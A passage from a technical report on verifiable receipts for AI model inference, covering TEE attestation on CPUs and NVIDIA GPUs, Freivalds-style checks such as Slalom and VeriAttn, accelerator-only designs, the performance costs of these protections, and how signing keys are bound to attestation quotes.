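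| Shared CPU and GPU address space | Some queue pointers exposed and unsigned, though the commands themselves carry signatures |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, and the "finished" signal unprotected |
| CUDA, which carries the model's data and kernels | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The exposed metadata is mainly a privacy problem. An operator who can see that a command arrived, or how large a transfer was, learns something about the workload but can't use it to forge an answer. The operator can also alter the queue positions for management commands, which is more serious for receipts. Gu and colleagues believe this could reorder, repeat or omit commands, and so partly undermine the integrity of execution. They recommend that NVIDIA encrypt this metadata too. They didn't report any attack that changed a model's output, and they told NVIDIA about all their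 findings.

Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect the most important route for a receipt, which runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA carries the prompt, the weights, the model's kernels and the answer. They could see it fetch the right session keys, but had to infer how it used them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* adds some evidence from newer hardware. During a copy of 8.25 GiB from the GPU, a probe on the decryption software recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB in total, so the bulk data from the GPU was encrypted. The test doesn't cover the commands that launch kernels, and for those a verifier has to trust NVIDIA's closed code.

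### Why the GPU doesn't sign the answer

The GPU has a private key that the operator can't reach, but signing on the GPU wouldn't show which model produced the output. The measurements in the GPU's report cover firmware and configuration but not the weights or the model's kernels, which are loaded later as ordinary data. Apart from the nonce, the report would be identical whether the GPU was running the promised model or one that was cheaper to run.

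NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026) also describe no interface through which an application could have the GPU sign its data. The guide's complete sample result for two GPUs lists the hardware model, the nonce, the driver and VBIOS versions, the state of the certificates, whether secure boot was on and debugging off, and whether the measurements matched. No field refers to an input, an output or an AI model.

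Encrypting the traffic does not solve this problem. Each token the GPU returns has an authentication tag, which lets the software in the virtual machine check that nobody changed the token on the way. But the virtual machine holds the same secret key as the GPU and could have made the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to a third party that the token came from the GPU unchanged.

The nonce looks more promising, because the GPU signs it and the caller chooses it. It is 32 bytes long, exactly the size of a SHA-256 hash. The software could therefore compute

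n = SHA-256(c ‖ SHA-256(answer)),

where c is the verifier's own random challenge, and ask the GPU for a report with n as the nonce. The verifier could recompute n from the answer and would find it under a signature that leads back to NVIDIA.

Suppose, however, that the operator has another H100 in a confidential virtual machine and chooses the software that runs there. The operator writes a refusal by hand, computes n and requests a report. The report passes every check because the GPU has genuine firmware and is in the right mode, even though no model has run. The signature shows that a real GPU received a 32-byte number and that somebody already knew the answer's hash when the GPU made the report. The second fact helps establish the order of events, but neither shows how the answer was produced.

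Limiting GPU report requests to approved software would still depend on the CPU's quote, which is the verifier's evidence of which software made the request. If the quote is sound, the approved software can sign the answer with its own key in microseconds, and a new GPU report for every answer adds only delay.

NVIDIA could add a function that hashes a region of GPU memory and signs the result, but the signature would not show that a model computed the answer, because a program could copy a handwritten answer into GPU memory and request a signature on it. To show that, the GPU would also have to measure the weights, the input and every kernel that ran. The virtual machine already contains the software that loads the weights and launches the kernels, so it is much easier to measure that software and let it sign. Some designs trust only one of the two chips, but they need different hardware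 or a different way of checking the computation.

### Tying the GPU's report to the virtual machine

Composite attestation checks the TDX quote and the GPU's report together. In Intel's version, software in the virtual machine collects both and sends them to Intel Trust Authority, an online service. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU's report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA returns a signed result, which Intel includes in its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

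The verifier still has to check the token's TDX status as well as its overall GPU result. In Intel's sample composite token, the GPUs pass every check, but the status of the TDX platform is "OutOfDate", meaning it lacks security updates. A program that checked only the overall GPU result would accept the token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. A local verifier avoids calling that service, but it still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation checks.

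CENSUS warns that a customer who accepts such a token without comparing it with the original quote is trusting the online service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found and reported a bug in Intel's service. Anyone who keeps receipts as evidence should also keep the original quote and GPU report, because Intel's sample token expires after five minutes and a dispute may arise a year later.

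A token with two good results doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine. Intel's guide allows the GPU to be in a different server from the attested virtual machine. Even a shared nonce wouldn't prove that they are attached, because the operator could pass it to a GPU elsewhere and return a valid report. An operator who could also forge the CPU's quote could combine it with another machine's GPU report, as the TEE.fail attack did.

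The link therefore depends on the software in the virtual machine, which must confirm that the GPU in the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted session and refuse to send work to any other. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report gives no assurance about the driver, which sets up that session. A malicious driver could interfere with the keys or send the prompt elsewhere while the real GPU produced a valid report. The CPU side must therefore measure the driver too. CENSUS suggests using existing Linux tools for this, such as dm-verity, which checks every block of a disk image against a known hash.

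The composite method didn't yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests in April 2025, so CENSUS linked the two checks by hand. The client sent a nonce. The server made a new key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the quote's report data. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection that accepted only that certificate, and received the GPU's result through it, so it knew the result came from the attested virtual machine. However, the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client had to trust the measured software to request a fresh report.

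For receipts, the software can collect the GPU's report first and then fill the quote's report data with

SHA-256(nonce ‖ public signing key ‖ SHA-256(GPU report)).

A single quote then covers both the signing key and the GPU's report, and nobody can later replace the report with one from a different GPU. The nonce for the GPU's report should also be derived from the verifier's nonce. This formula still relies on the software to pick the right GPU, but the verifier can check that software through its measurement.

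*OpenPcc* comes close to this arrangement. At startup, its serving software creates a key pair in the virtual machine. Intel's client combines the public key with the service's nonce, and a SHA-512 hash of the two goes into the report data. Before encrypting a prompt, the user's software checks the signature on Intel's token, compares the token's contents with a list of requirements and recomputes the hash. The key is used for encryption and doesn't sign answers. A user can therefore be confident about where an answer came from but can't prove it to anyone else, because the user's software has the same session key as the server and could have encrypted a false answer. A builder could fix this by including the hash of a second key, for signing, in the report data.

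Two other parts of *OpenPcc* would need work before anyone relied on its receipts. Its comparison table lists the system's software as something outsiders can rebuild and check, but the prototype starts from an ordinary Debian image, and the reproducible build is still future work. The description of the client mentions only one CPU measurement, that of the virtual machine's firmware. On TDX, separate registers record what loads after the firmware, including the operating system, so a verifier who ignored them could miss a change to the serving software.

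### Direct connections and multiple GPUs

Staging buffers exist because the GPU can't reach the virtual machine's private memory. A newer standard, TDISP, would let it do so safely. The processor's trusted firmware first checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the device. After that, the hardware encrypts all traffic on the PCIe link, and the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. With TDX Connect, each transfer is marked as coming from a trusted device, and the processor lets only devices assigned to a virtual machine access its memory.

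This would be useful for receipts in two ways. Software would no longer need to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu and colleagues found exposed metadata in the software that does this now. The processor would also enforce the attachment of a GPU to a virtual machine, although a remote verifier would benefit only if the evidence it receives records the attachment.

NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell, the next one, lists both staging buffers and direct access as ways to connect a GPU. Gu and colleagues found from the notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver that, in practice, both generations supported only staging buffers. The first Linux support for encrypting the PCIe link arrived in version 6.19, in February 2026. The Blackwell benchmark, from mid-2026, still describes the hardware and driver support as not yet shipping on its system.

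Running a model on more than one GPU adds a connection between the GPUs. If the operator in the example had promised the 16-bit version of the model, its 140 gigabytes would need at least two H100s. These exchange intermediate results through switch chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for this called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight H100-generation GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but the mode encrypts only the PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed.

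An operator who altered NVLink traffic could change an answer while every GPU and switch still passed attestation. This would take specialised equipment on very fast connections, so many customers could reasonably ignore the risk, but a treaty verifier checking a government that physically controls the servers should not.

Blackwell GPUs close this gap by encrypting NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says this protection covers up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends it to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single security domain. Either a receipt from such a rack would have to identify the GPUs that worked on the answer, or the verifier would have to require all 72 to pass attestation.

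Spreading a model over separate servers is harder. The Blackwell benchmark notes that confidential-computing mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. According to *OpenPcc*, nobody has yet specified how an attestation should describe a model that runs across several machines. At a minimum, the verifier would need a quote from each virtual machine and a report from each GPU, plus evidence that the machines accepted data only from one another.

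### What protected inference costs

Nearly all the cost comes from moving data and commands, because the GPU computes at almost the same speed with the protection on. The Blackwell benchmark ran the same models with and without it on a server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, an increase of about 12. The extra time for each token step is roughly

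number of launches × 12 microseconds.

With vLLM, a common program for serving models, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 185 kernel launches per step. Each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, so output speed fell by a third. For a 400-token answer, this adds about 0.9 seconds. The remedy is to record many launches in advance and submit them together as a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, the protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when it launched kernels individually, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

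The second large slowdown comes from reading each token back. Serving software normally does this while the GPU is already computing the next step, but in confidential-computing mode the copy makes the GPU wait. In the benchmark, moving the copy to a separate thread removed most of the loss. The table shows the benchmark's main results for SGLang, another serving program, along with figures from NVIDIA and *OpenPcc*.

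| Hardware | Model and workload | Software | Loss of output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | Standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| One B200 | Quantized Qwen2.5-72B, ten combinations of prompt and answer length, 32 requests at once | Patched SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers, 32 requests at once | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
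| Eight B200s | The same | Patched SGLang | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Eight B200s | The same model with 256-token answers | Patched SGLang | 14.4% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | Patched SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| One H100 | Llama-3 8B, 128-token answers, batches of up to 64 | vLLM with *OpenPcc* | Median 3.8% |

The second row is closest to the running example, which also serves a model of about 70 billion parameters from one GPU, though the B200 is a newer chip. The benchmark's summary gives the single-GPU overhead as under 1%, which holds for the tests with 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers but not for all ten combinations. NVIDIA's headline similarly advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings in its table reach that figure.

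With several GPUs, NVLink encryption causes a slowdown that better software can't remove. In the benchmark, the data rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second in an operation that combines results from all the GPUs, and from 149 to 130 in one where every GPU sends data to every other. The benchmark lists both losses as 10%, but these figures work out at 16% and 13%. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the performance loss is greatest for short answers. In a series of tests on eight B200s, it fell from 14.4% to about 1% as answers grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

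*OpenPcc* also measured the delay before the first token. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median increase over an unprotected service with the same gateway was 6.7%. The increase was below 10% in 11 combinations, but it was 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt because the GPU had so little work to do that fixed overhead made up a large share of the delay.

Composite attestation itself took 2.03 seconds once the system had warmed up, mostly in calls to outside services, and 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The checks on the user's side took another 1.53 milliseconds. If N requests share one attestation, the cost of each is

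2,032 / N + 1.53 milliseconds.

Intel's attestation token lasts five minutes, which is enough time for about 206 answers of 128 tokens at the speed *OpenPcc* measured for a single stream of requests. Sharing one composite attestation among those answers adds about 11 milliseconds to each. A new attestation for every answer would add the full two seconds.

Loading the weights is slower too. The benchmark measured about 10 gigabytes per second from the virtual machine to the GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At the two slower speeds, the example's 70 gigabytes would take 7 to 20 seconds to load, still less than the 55 seconds needed to hash them.

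## Trusting only the CPU or only the accelerator

A receipt from a server with TDX and an H100 depends on both chips. If the GPU has a hidden flaw, or the verifier doesn't trust NVIDIA, a valid quote from the CPU doesn't help, because the software that signs the receipt accepts whatever numbers the GPU returns. Two other arrangements need only one trusted chip. In the first, the CPU's TEE holds the signing key and checks the work of an ordinary GPU. In the second, the accelerator protects itself, so the host needs no TEE.

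### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a matrix X, with one row for each token, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get Y = XW. The GPU can do this and send Y to the TEE, but this saves the TEE no work if it has to repeat the multiplication to check Y. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation.

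The software in the TEE draws a random vector s, keeps it secret, and computes the vector Ws once. For each Y that comes back, it tests whether

Ys = X(Ws).

A correct Y always passes, because (XW)s and X(Ws) are the same thing. If Y is wrong, the error matrix D = Y − XW has at least one nonzero entry. Call its row d and its column j. The test can pass only if Ds = 0, which for this row means

dⱼsⱼ = −(the sum of dᵢsᵢ over every other column i).

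At most one value of sⱼ satisfies this equation, whatever the other entries of s are. If the software picked sⱼ at random from N possible values, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/N. With k independent random vectors, a wrong Y has to pass all k tests, and the bound falls to 1/Nᵏ.

The vector s has to stay secret because anyone who knew it could choose an error D with Ds = 0. The host can't read the TEE's memory, so the software can use the same s for many products. Using it n times raises the bound by at most a factor of n.

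Suppose the prompt in the running example is 400 tokens long, so that X is 400 by 8,192 and W is 8,192 by 8,192. Computing Y takes

400 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 26.8 billion multiply-adds,

while checking it takes

2 × 400 × 8,192 ≈ 6.6 million,

about 4,100 times fewer. Preparing Ws takes another 67 million, but only once, when the weights load. The ratio is the same when the model writes its answer and X has a single row.

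The check also ties the answer to the model hash in the receipt, if the software computes Ws from the same bytes it hashed. If the operator runs a 4-bit copy on the GPU, the products come from different weights and fail the check. The receipt then needs no evidence from the GPU.

### Slalom and the problem of rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. GPUs normally run models using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so Ys and X(Ws) come out slightly different even when nobody has cheated. An exact test would reject honest work, and a test with some tolerance lets small errors through.

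*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) introduced this way of splitting a neural network between a TEE and a GPU, and avoided rounding errors by using whole numbers. It multiplied every weight and input by 2⁸, rounded the result, and calculated modulo a prime just below 2²⁴, which was larger than any value in its models. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The running example would need a larger prime. If weights and inputs are signed 8-bit whole numbers, each product can reach 2¹⁴, and a sum of 8,192 of them can reach 2²⁷ in either direction, so the prime has to exceed 2²⁸.

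In Slalom, an ordinary NVIDIA GPU computed the linear layers. An SGX program checked them and did the non-linear steps itself, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These steps are hard to check but made up only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, an image classifier. With two secret vectors, whose entries came from about a million possible values, the chance of fooling the SGX program on a 50-layer network was below 1 in 22 billion. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, a 400-token chat answer requires 224,000 checks, which raises the bound to about 1 in 5 million. A third vector would lower it by a factor of about a million.

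Slalom ran VGG16 about 20 times as fast as the SGX program alone. On the standard version of MobileNet, a smaller classifier, it was only 3.6 times as fast, below the range of 6 to 20 given in the paper's abstract. The SGX program alone processed 16 MobileNet images per second and the GPU alone processed 900, so Slalom ran MobileNet at less than a tenth of the GPU's speed.

Slalom can also hide the prompt from the host. The TEE adds a random mask r to an input x, the GPU returns (x + r)W, and the TEE subtracts rW, which it computed earlier. Each mask can be used only once, so the TEE has to do as much multiplication in advance as the GPU does later. That suits a service with long idle periods, but not a busy chat service. The host can see the weights with or without the masks.

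### Attention and VeriAttn

Language models add a step called attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, the model derives three matrices from the text, Q, K and V, and computes

S = QKᵀ / √d,  E = exp(S),  U = EV,

where d is the number of columns in Q. It then divides each row of U by the sum of the same row of E.

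Freivalds' check doesn't cover the exponentials, and computing them on the CPU means moving a lot of data. S and E each have an entry for every pair of tokens. For a 6,000-token prompt, that is 36 million entries per head, or 72 MB at 16 bits per entry. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 heads across its layers, so about 74 GB would have to go to the CPU and the same amount would have to come back.

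*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured about 15 GB per second between the GPU and the memory it shared with a TDX virtual machine. At that rate, the transfer in each direction would take about five seconds. Their system, VeriAttn, therefore computes the exponentials on the GPU, along with the rest of the attention arithmetic. The GPU still has to send E to the TEE for checking, but the TEE doesn't have to send it back. While one part of the matrix is in transit, the GPU computes the next and the TEE checks the previous one. The layers outside attention can use Slalom's method.

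The TEE checks U = EV with a version of Freivalds' test for floating-point numbers. It draws the entries of a secret vector w from a normal distribution and accepts U if E(Vw) and Uw differ by no more than a tolerance ε in any row. If σ is the length of the largest row of errors, a wrong U passes one test with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance passes with probability of at most 8%, and passes ten tests in a row about once in 100 billion tries. An error half the size of the tolerance can pass all ten tests 63% of the time.

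For the exponentials, take one row of scores s₁ to s_L and the values y₁ to y_L that the GPU returns. Each yᵢ should equal exp(sᵢ). The TEE picks secret whole numbers a₁ to a_L and tests whether

log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × … × y_L^a_L) ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_L s_L.

This replaces L exponentials with one logarithm. The TEE doesn't need the individual scores either. Each score is the product of one row of Q with a row of K, so the TEE can add up the weighted rows of K first and multiply the sum by the row of Q once. If the GPU returns a single wrong value, the left side always changes. If it returns several wrong values, their effects cancel exactly with probability at most 1/N, where N is the number of values that each aᵢ can take.

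For a 6,000-token prompt on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while recomputing them in the TEE took 2.34 seconds. Chen and colleagues also corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 trials of each check. The TEE caught every corruption and rejected none of the 1,000 clean runs. But Chen and colleagues altered entries at random, by 1% or by 0.01, whichever was larger. A dishonest operator would choose changes that stay within the tolerance, which the researchers set at twice the largest difference seen in honest runs. They didn't test how far such changes could steer an answer.

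*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a CPU's TEE to check model training on ordinary GPUs and faces the same problem. It treats the tolerance as an attack surface, so its software keeps a running total of the small discrepancies it finds and limits that total. VeriAttn would benefit from a similar limit.

### How much speed the checks give up

Chen and colleagues ran four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU. They compared VeriAttn with running the whole model on the CPU inside the TEE and with splitting the work as Slalom does.

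| Task | Gain over the CPU alone | Gain over Slalom's split |
|---|---|---|
| First token after a 6,000-token prompt | 3.14 to 5.19 times | 2.60 to 3.38 times |
| Average token in a 10,000-token answer | 2.21 to 3.15 times | 3.86 to 5.42 times |

The second row implies that, for long answers, Slalom's split was slower than leaving the GPU idle. Models cache K and V for earlier tokens, and the split was slow partly because the test limited the GPU to 2,000 tokens of this cache, although the card has 96 GB of memory. The rest stayed in the TEE.

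The paper doesn't compare VeriAttn with an unprotected GPU or with confidential-computing mode, but its hardware figures allow a rough estimate. Writing tokens is limited mainly by memory speed, which is 4 TB per second on the H20 and at most 0.5 TB per second on a server CPU. If the GPU alone is about eight times as fast as the CPU, then VeriAttn, at best 3.15 times as fast as the CPU, is still at least 2.5 times slower than the GPU. For long prompts, raw computing power matters more. Chen and colleagues put it at 145 trillion operations per second for the GPU and 1.2 trillion for the CPU, which suggests a gap of more than 20 times. Confidential-computing mode slows a large model by only a few per cent with well-tuned software. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip but took about 100 times as long as VeriAttn in the same tests.

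Checking a random sample is much faster. Ge and colleagues recompute only some training steps in the TEE, which adds 4.4 to 14.9% to the running time, whereas training entirely in the TEE takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Sampling works for training because, in their tests, an attacker gained little from tampering with only a few steps. A receipt covers a single answer, though, so if the software checked one answer in ten, a forged answer would go undetected nine times out of ten.

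Full checking makes the most sense when the verifier distrusts the GPU's maker or the operator's GPUs have no TEE. Ge and colleagues list the V100, A100 and RTX 4090 as GPUs without one. Full checking is slower, and VeriAttn also lets the operator read the prompts and the weights. Slalom's masks would be hard to apply to VeriAttn because they protect one multiplication at a time, while VeriAttn runs a chain of steps on the GPU before returning anything to the TEE.

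### An accelerator that needs no trusted host

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) instead makes an AI accelerator the only trusted part of the machine and assumes that the attacker controls the host completely. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues developed the design further in *GUARDAIN*. Most of the team worked at Huawei, and the prototype is modified firmware for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU) with 32 GB of memory.

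As with the H100, trust starts with a key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip, and the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The chip records a measurement of that firmware at startup, and its security module derives fresh keys for each session from the fused key. The model owner and the user each agree on a separate secret key with the chip, which sends both its signed firmware version.

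The host copies the encrypted weights and prompt into the chip's memory and tells the chip to run the model. Before decrypting anything, the chip removes the mappings (address-table entries) that let the host reach that memory. If the removal fails, the run stops. After the run, the chip encrypts the result, erases the prompt and gives the host access to the encrypted result only. The weights stay locked until somebody unloads the model or resets the chip.

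The host also writes the list of tasks that the chip carries out, such as "multiply these matrices" or "copy this block". It could insert a task that copies weights into the output, or leave out a layer. The chip therefore checks the list before it starts. The model owner supplies authentication codes for the program behind each task and for the order of the programs. The user adds another code for the programs' starting addresses. If the list doesn't match the codes, the chip doesn't run it.

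If this design were used for receipts, the chip would have to check the addresses of each program's inputs, or a host might run the right program on the wrong data. The codes cover the programs and where they start, but Dhar and colleagues don't describe a check on the input addresses, which are in the same task entries. They also assume that the cloud provider has a public-key infrastructure for authenticating the chip. A provider that isn't trusted could certify a fake chip, so in that case the certificate has to come from the chip's manufacturer.

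Once the model has loaded, the protection slows it very little on long inputs. With 2,000-token inputs, the slowdown was 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.91% for the much smaller GPT-Neo-125M. With 50-token inputs, GPT-Neo slowed by 16%, because there was too little computation to overlap with the encryption. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71% longer, an extra 0.17 seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama, removing the host's memory mappings took about 7 seconds with standard 4 KB pages, but about 15 microseconds per gigabyte with 1 GB pages.

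All these tests ran one request at a time, and the design doesn't allow several users to share a chip. Commercial services process many users' requests together to keep their hardware busy, so the loss of throughput would far exceed 0.028%. The design also works on only one chip. At 8 bits, a 70-billion-parameter Llama needs 73.4 GB, more than two 910As can hold. Splitting the model would require encrypting the traffic between chips, which can reach 60 GB per second, but the chip's processors can encrypt at most 6.1 GB per second.

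### Whether the accelerator could sign its own answers

GuardAIn encrypts each result with a key that the user also holds, rather than signing it, so, as with *OpenPcc*, the user can't prove the result's origin to a third party. To sign results, the firmware would need a separate key, made on the chip and certified under the fused key together with the firmware measurement.

The chip already has much of the information that an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report lacks. It checks the programs that run, and it decrypts the weights itself, so it could hash them. It would have to publish the hash, because the existing authentication codes show only that the model owner, who may also be the operator, approved the weights.

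In GuardAIn, the chip never receives any text. The user's browser converts the prompt to token numbers, and the chip returns logits, the scores software uses to pick the next token. A signature could cover the token numbers and the logits, and a verifier could repeat the conversion from text. To check the answer, the verifier would also need the logits for each of its tokens and a record of the random draws used to pick them. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so at 2 bytes per score, a 400-token answer would come with about 103 MB of logits.

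Moving the tokenizer and the sampling onto the chip, which has four general-purpose processor cores as well as its 32 AI cores, would be more practical. The firmware would then handle the whole exchange, including the system prompt, the sampling settings, the nonce and the loop that feeds each new token back into the model. It should derive its random draws from the user's nonce and a secret on the chip, so that the host can't rerun the prompt to select among different answers. The chip would then do the work of the confidential virtual machine. The verifier would have to trust one chip maker instead of two, but only that maker could install the firmware or fix a bug in it.

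### SAGE and trust built in software

Before GPUs with their own TEEs were common, researchers looked for ways to establish trust in an ordinary GPU without a key in the chip. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) does this by timing a computation on an A100. An SGX program on the same machine sends the GPU a random challenge, and the GPU runs a function that uses all its processors and registers to compute a checksum of the function's own code. If an attacker changes the code, the checksum should come out wrong or late. If the checksum is correct and on time, the SGX program and the GPU agree on a key, and the GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

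The timing margin was small. The genuine function took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. The fastest run with one extra instruction that did nothing took 0.4966 seconds. The Intel processor took 102 seconds to compute the expected checksum. This version also lacked self-modifying code, which SAGE needs to stop an attacker from checksumming a clean copy while running an altered one. Adding it cut the GPU's utilisation to 75%, which left more unused capacity where an attacker could hide extra work.

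SAGE needs no secret in the GPU that an attacker could extract. But the verifier has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that attackers are remote and can't change the hardware. An operator who owns the server could install a faster GPU and use the time saved to cheat, so SAGE can't support receipts meant to catch a cheating operator.

For a model the size of the running example, the attested GPU is the only practical choice today. The table compares it with the alternatives. In every case the verifier also has to trust the measured software or firmware.

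| Arrangement | Hardware the verifier must trust | What stays secret from the operator | Speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the CPU's TEE | CPU | Weights and prompts | 8 to 9 times slower than a GPU in the training tests of Ge and colleagues | On sale |
| CPU's TEE with a GPU in confidential-computing mode | CPU and GPU | Weights and prompts | A few per cent slower than an unprotected GPU, for large models on tuned software | On sale, for the H100 and later |
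| CPU's TEE checking an ordinary GPU, with VeriAttn | CPU | Nothing | 2 to 5 times faster than the CPU alone | Research prototype, for any GPU |
| CPU's TEE checking an ordinary GPU, with Slalom and masks | CPU | Prompts | 4 to 11 times faster than the CPU alone, for image classifiers | Research prototype, for any GPU |
| Accelerator alone, with GuardAIn | Accelerator | Weights and prompts, but not the model's structure | Under 0.1% slower for Llama models, one request at a time | Research prototype, for one Huawei chip |
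| CPU's TEE timing an ordinary GPU, with SAGE | CPU and GPU, in a machine the operator can't alter | Nothing, if the operator can alter the hardware | Under 5% slower for GPU programs that run longer than 14 milliseconds | Research prototype, for the A100 |

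## Keeping the signing key from the operator

Whichever chips a verifier trusts, a receipt is reliable only if the key that signed it stays secret. In the running example, that key is in the memory of the confidential virtual machine, where the operator's host software can't read it. But the operator usually chooses the software that starts in the virtual machine, and may also run the service that stores the key between restarts. Either role can let the operator get the key without attacking a chip.

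### Three layers of key

A signed answer depends on three layers of key, and different people could reach each one.

| Key | Origin | Use | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused key | The chip maker burns a secret into each chip | Deriving or certifying the attestation key | The chip maker, if it kept a copy, or somebody able to read the inside of the chip |
| Attestation key | The chip, or protected software from its maker, derives it | Signing quotes and GPU reports | The maker's firmware and protected software |
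| Signing key | The serving software creates it | Signing receipts | Any program with enough rights in the virtual machine, anyone who can log in there, and any service that stores a copy |

According to Phala's *Understanding TDX Attestation Reports* (2025), Intel's attestation key is in the quoting enclave, the protected program that signs quotes. The operator owns the machine but cannot ordinarily read that key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys by attacking the hardware, which takes equipment and skill. A chip maker would have an easier method, since it could certify a key that was never in a chip.

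On AMD processors, the attestation key changes with the firmware, and AMD's certificate for the key records the firmware's patch level. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in how WhatsApp checked this level. WhatsApp runs AI on private messages inside AMD's TEEs, and its app used to accept the firmware's own report of its patch level, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the app to read the level from AMD's certificate.

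The hardware gives the signing key no more protection than any other data in the virtual machine's memory, so the key's safety depends on the software running there and on everyone who can change that software.

### Binding the signing key to a quote

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The software in the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce.
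3. The software hashes the public key together with the nonce, puts the result in the report data and obtains a quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote and recomputes the hash, which shows that the measured software vouches for this public key.
5. The software signs each receipt with the private key, and the verifier checks the receipts against the same quote until the key expires.

It is better to hash the public key and nonce into TDX's 64-byte report data than to store them there directly, because hashing supports signature schemes with longer keys and lets one quote cover several keys. Direct storage would work for a single key from Ed25519, a common scheme, since the public key and a typical nonce are 32 bytes each and would exactly fill the field.

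Phala, a company that hosts AI models and other software in TEEs, does this with a keyset. Its gateway is a server in a TEE that receives customers' requests and forwards them to the machines that run the models. As Phala's *Attestation report* explains, the keyset lists the gateway's public keys for signing receipts, encrypting prompts and securing connections, along with an expiry time. RedPill, a service that sells access to models in TEEs, uses the same format, and NanoGPT, one of its resellers, documents the exact contents of the report data:

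SHA-256({"keyset_digest":"sha256:…","nonce":"…","purpose":"aci.report_data.v1"}) ‖ 32 zero bytes.

The keyset digest is a SHA-256 hash of the keyset. Both sides write the text between the braces in a standard form of JSON, so they hash identical bytes. The purpose label stops anyone from passing off a quote made for another use as evidence about receipt keys.

Each receipt includes the keyset digest and the name of the key that signed the receipt. The verifier finds that key in the keyset, checks the signature, and compares the digest with the one in the quote. The verifier also has to use the right report. NanoGPT warns that RedPill still serves an older report, whose quote covers the nonce and an older signing address but not the receipt keys. Even if that quote is valid, it provides no evidence about who signed a receipt.

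The verifier then has to identify the software. Phala's quotes cover a compose hash, which is the hash of a file that lists the containers to run and their settings. The report also names a source repository and a version, but the gateway fills in those labels itself, and Phala tells verifiers not to treat them as the trust anchor. According to a separate Phala guide, a passing check proves that a reviewed release is running only if the verifier obtained a list of approved compose hashes independently.

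Phala's scheme differs from the basic procedure at the first step, because the gateway doesn't generate its own keys. The documentation for its code, Dstack-TEE's *private-ai-gateway*, says that it loads them from a key management service and can't start with temporary ones. A quote looks the same whether the machine generated the key or loaded it. The *Verification guide* from another provider, io.net, therefore goes too far in telling customers that the binding proves that only the attested machine holds the private key. Phala at least discloses where its keys come from, in the report's "key_custody" field.

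The key also belongs to the gateway, while the GPU may be in a different machine run by another company. On 12 November 2026, NanoGPT found RedPill forwarding requests for five models to three other companies. For one of those companies, RedPill's record of its checks contained no hardware evidence. For another, the record covered only the company's gateway, not the machine running the model. Even if RedPill kept its signing key safe, the reliability of its receipts would still depend on how well it had checked the other company's machine. The running example avoids this problem by keeping the key in the same virtual machine that controls the GPU.

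### One quote per answer or one per key

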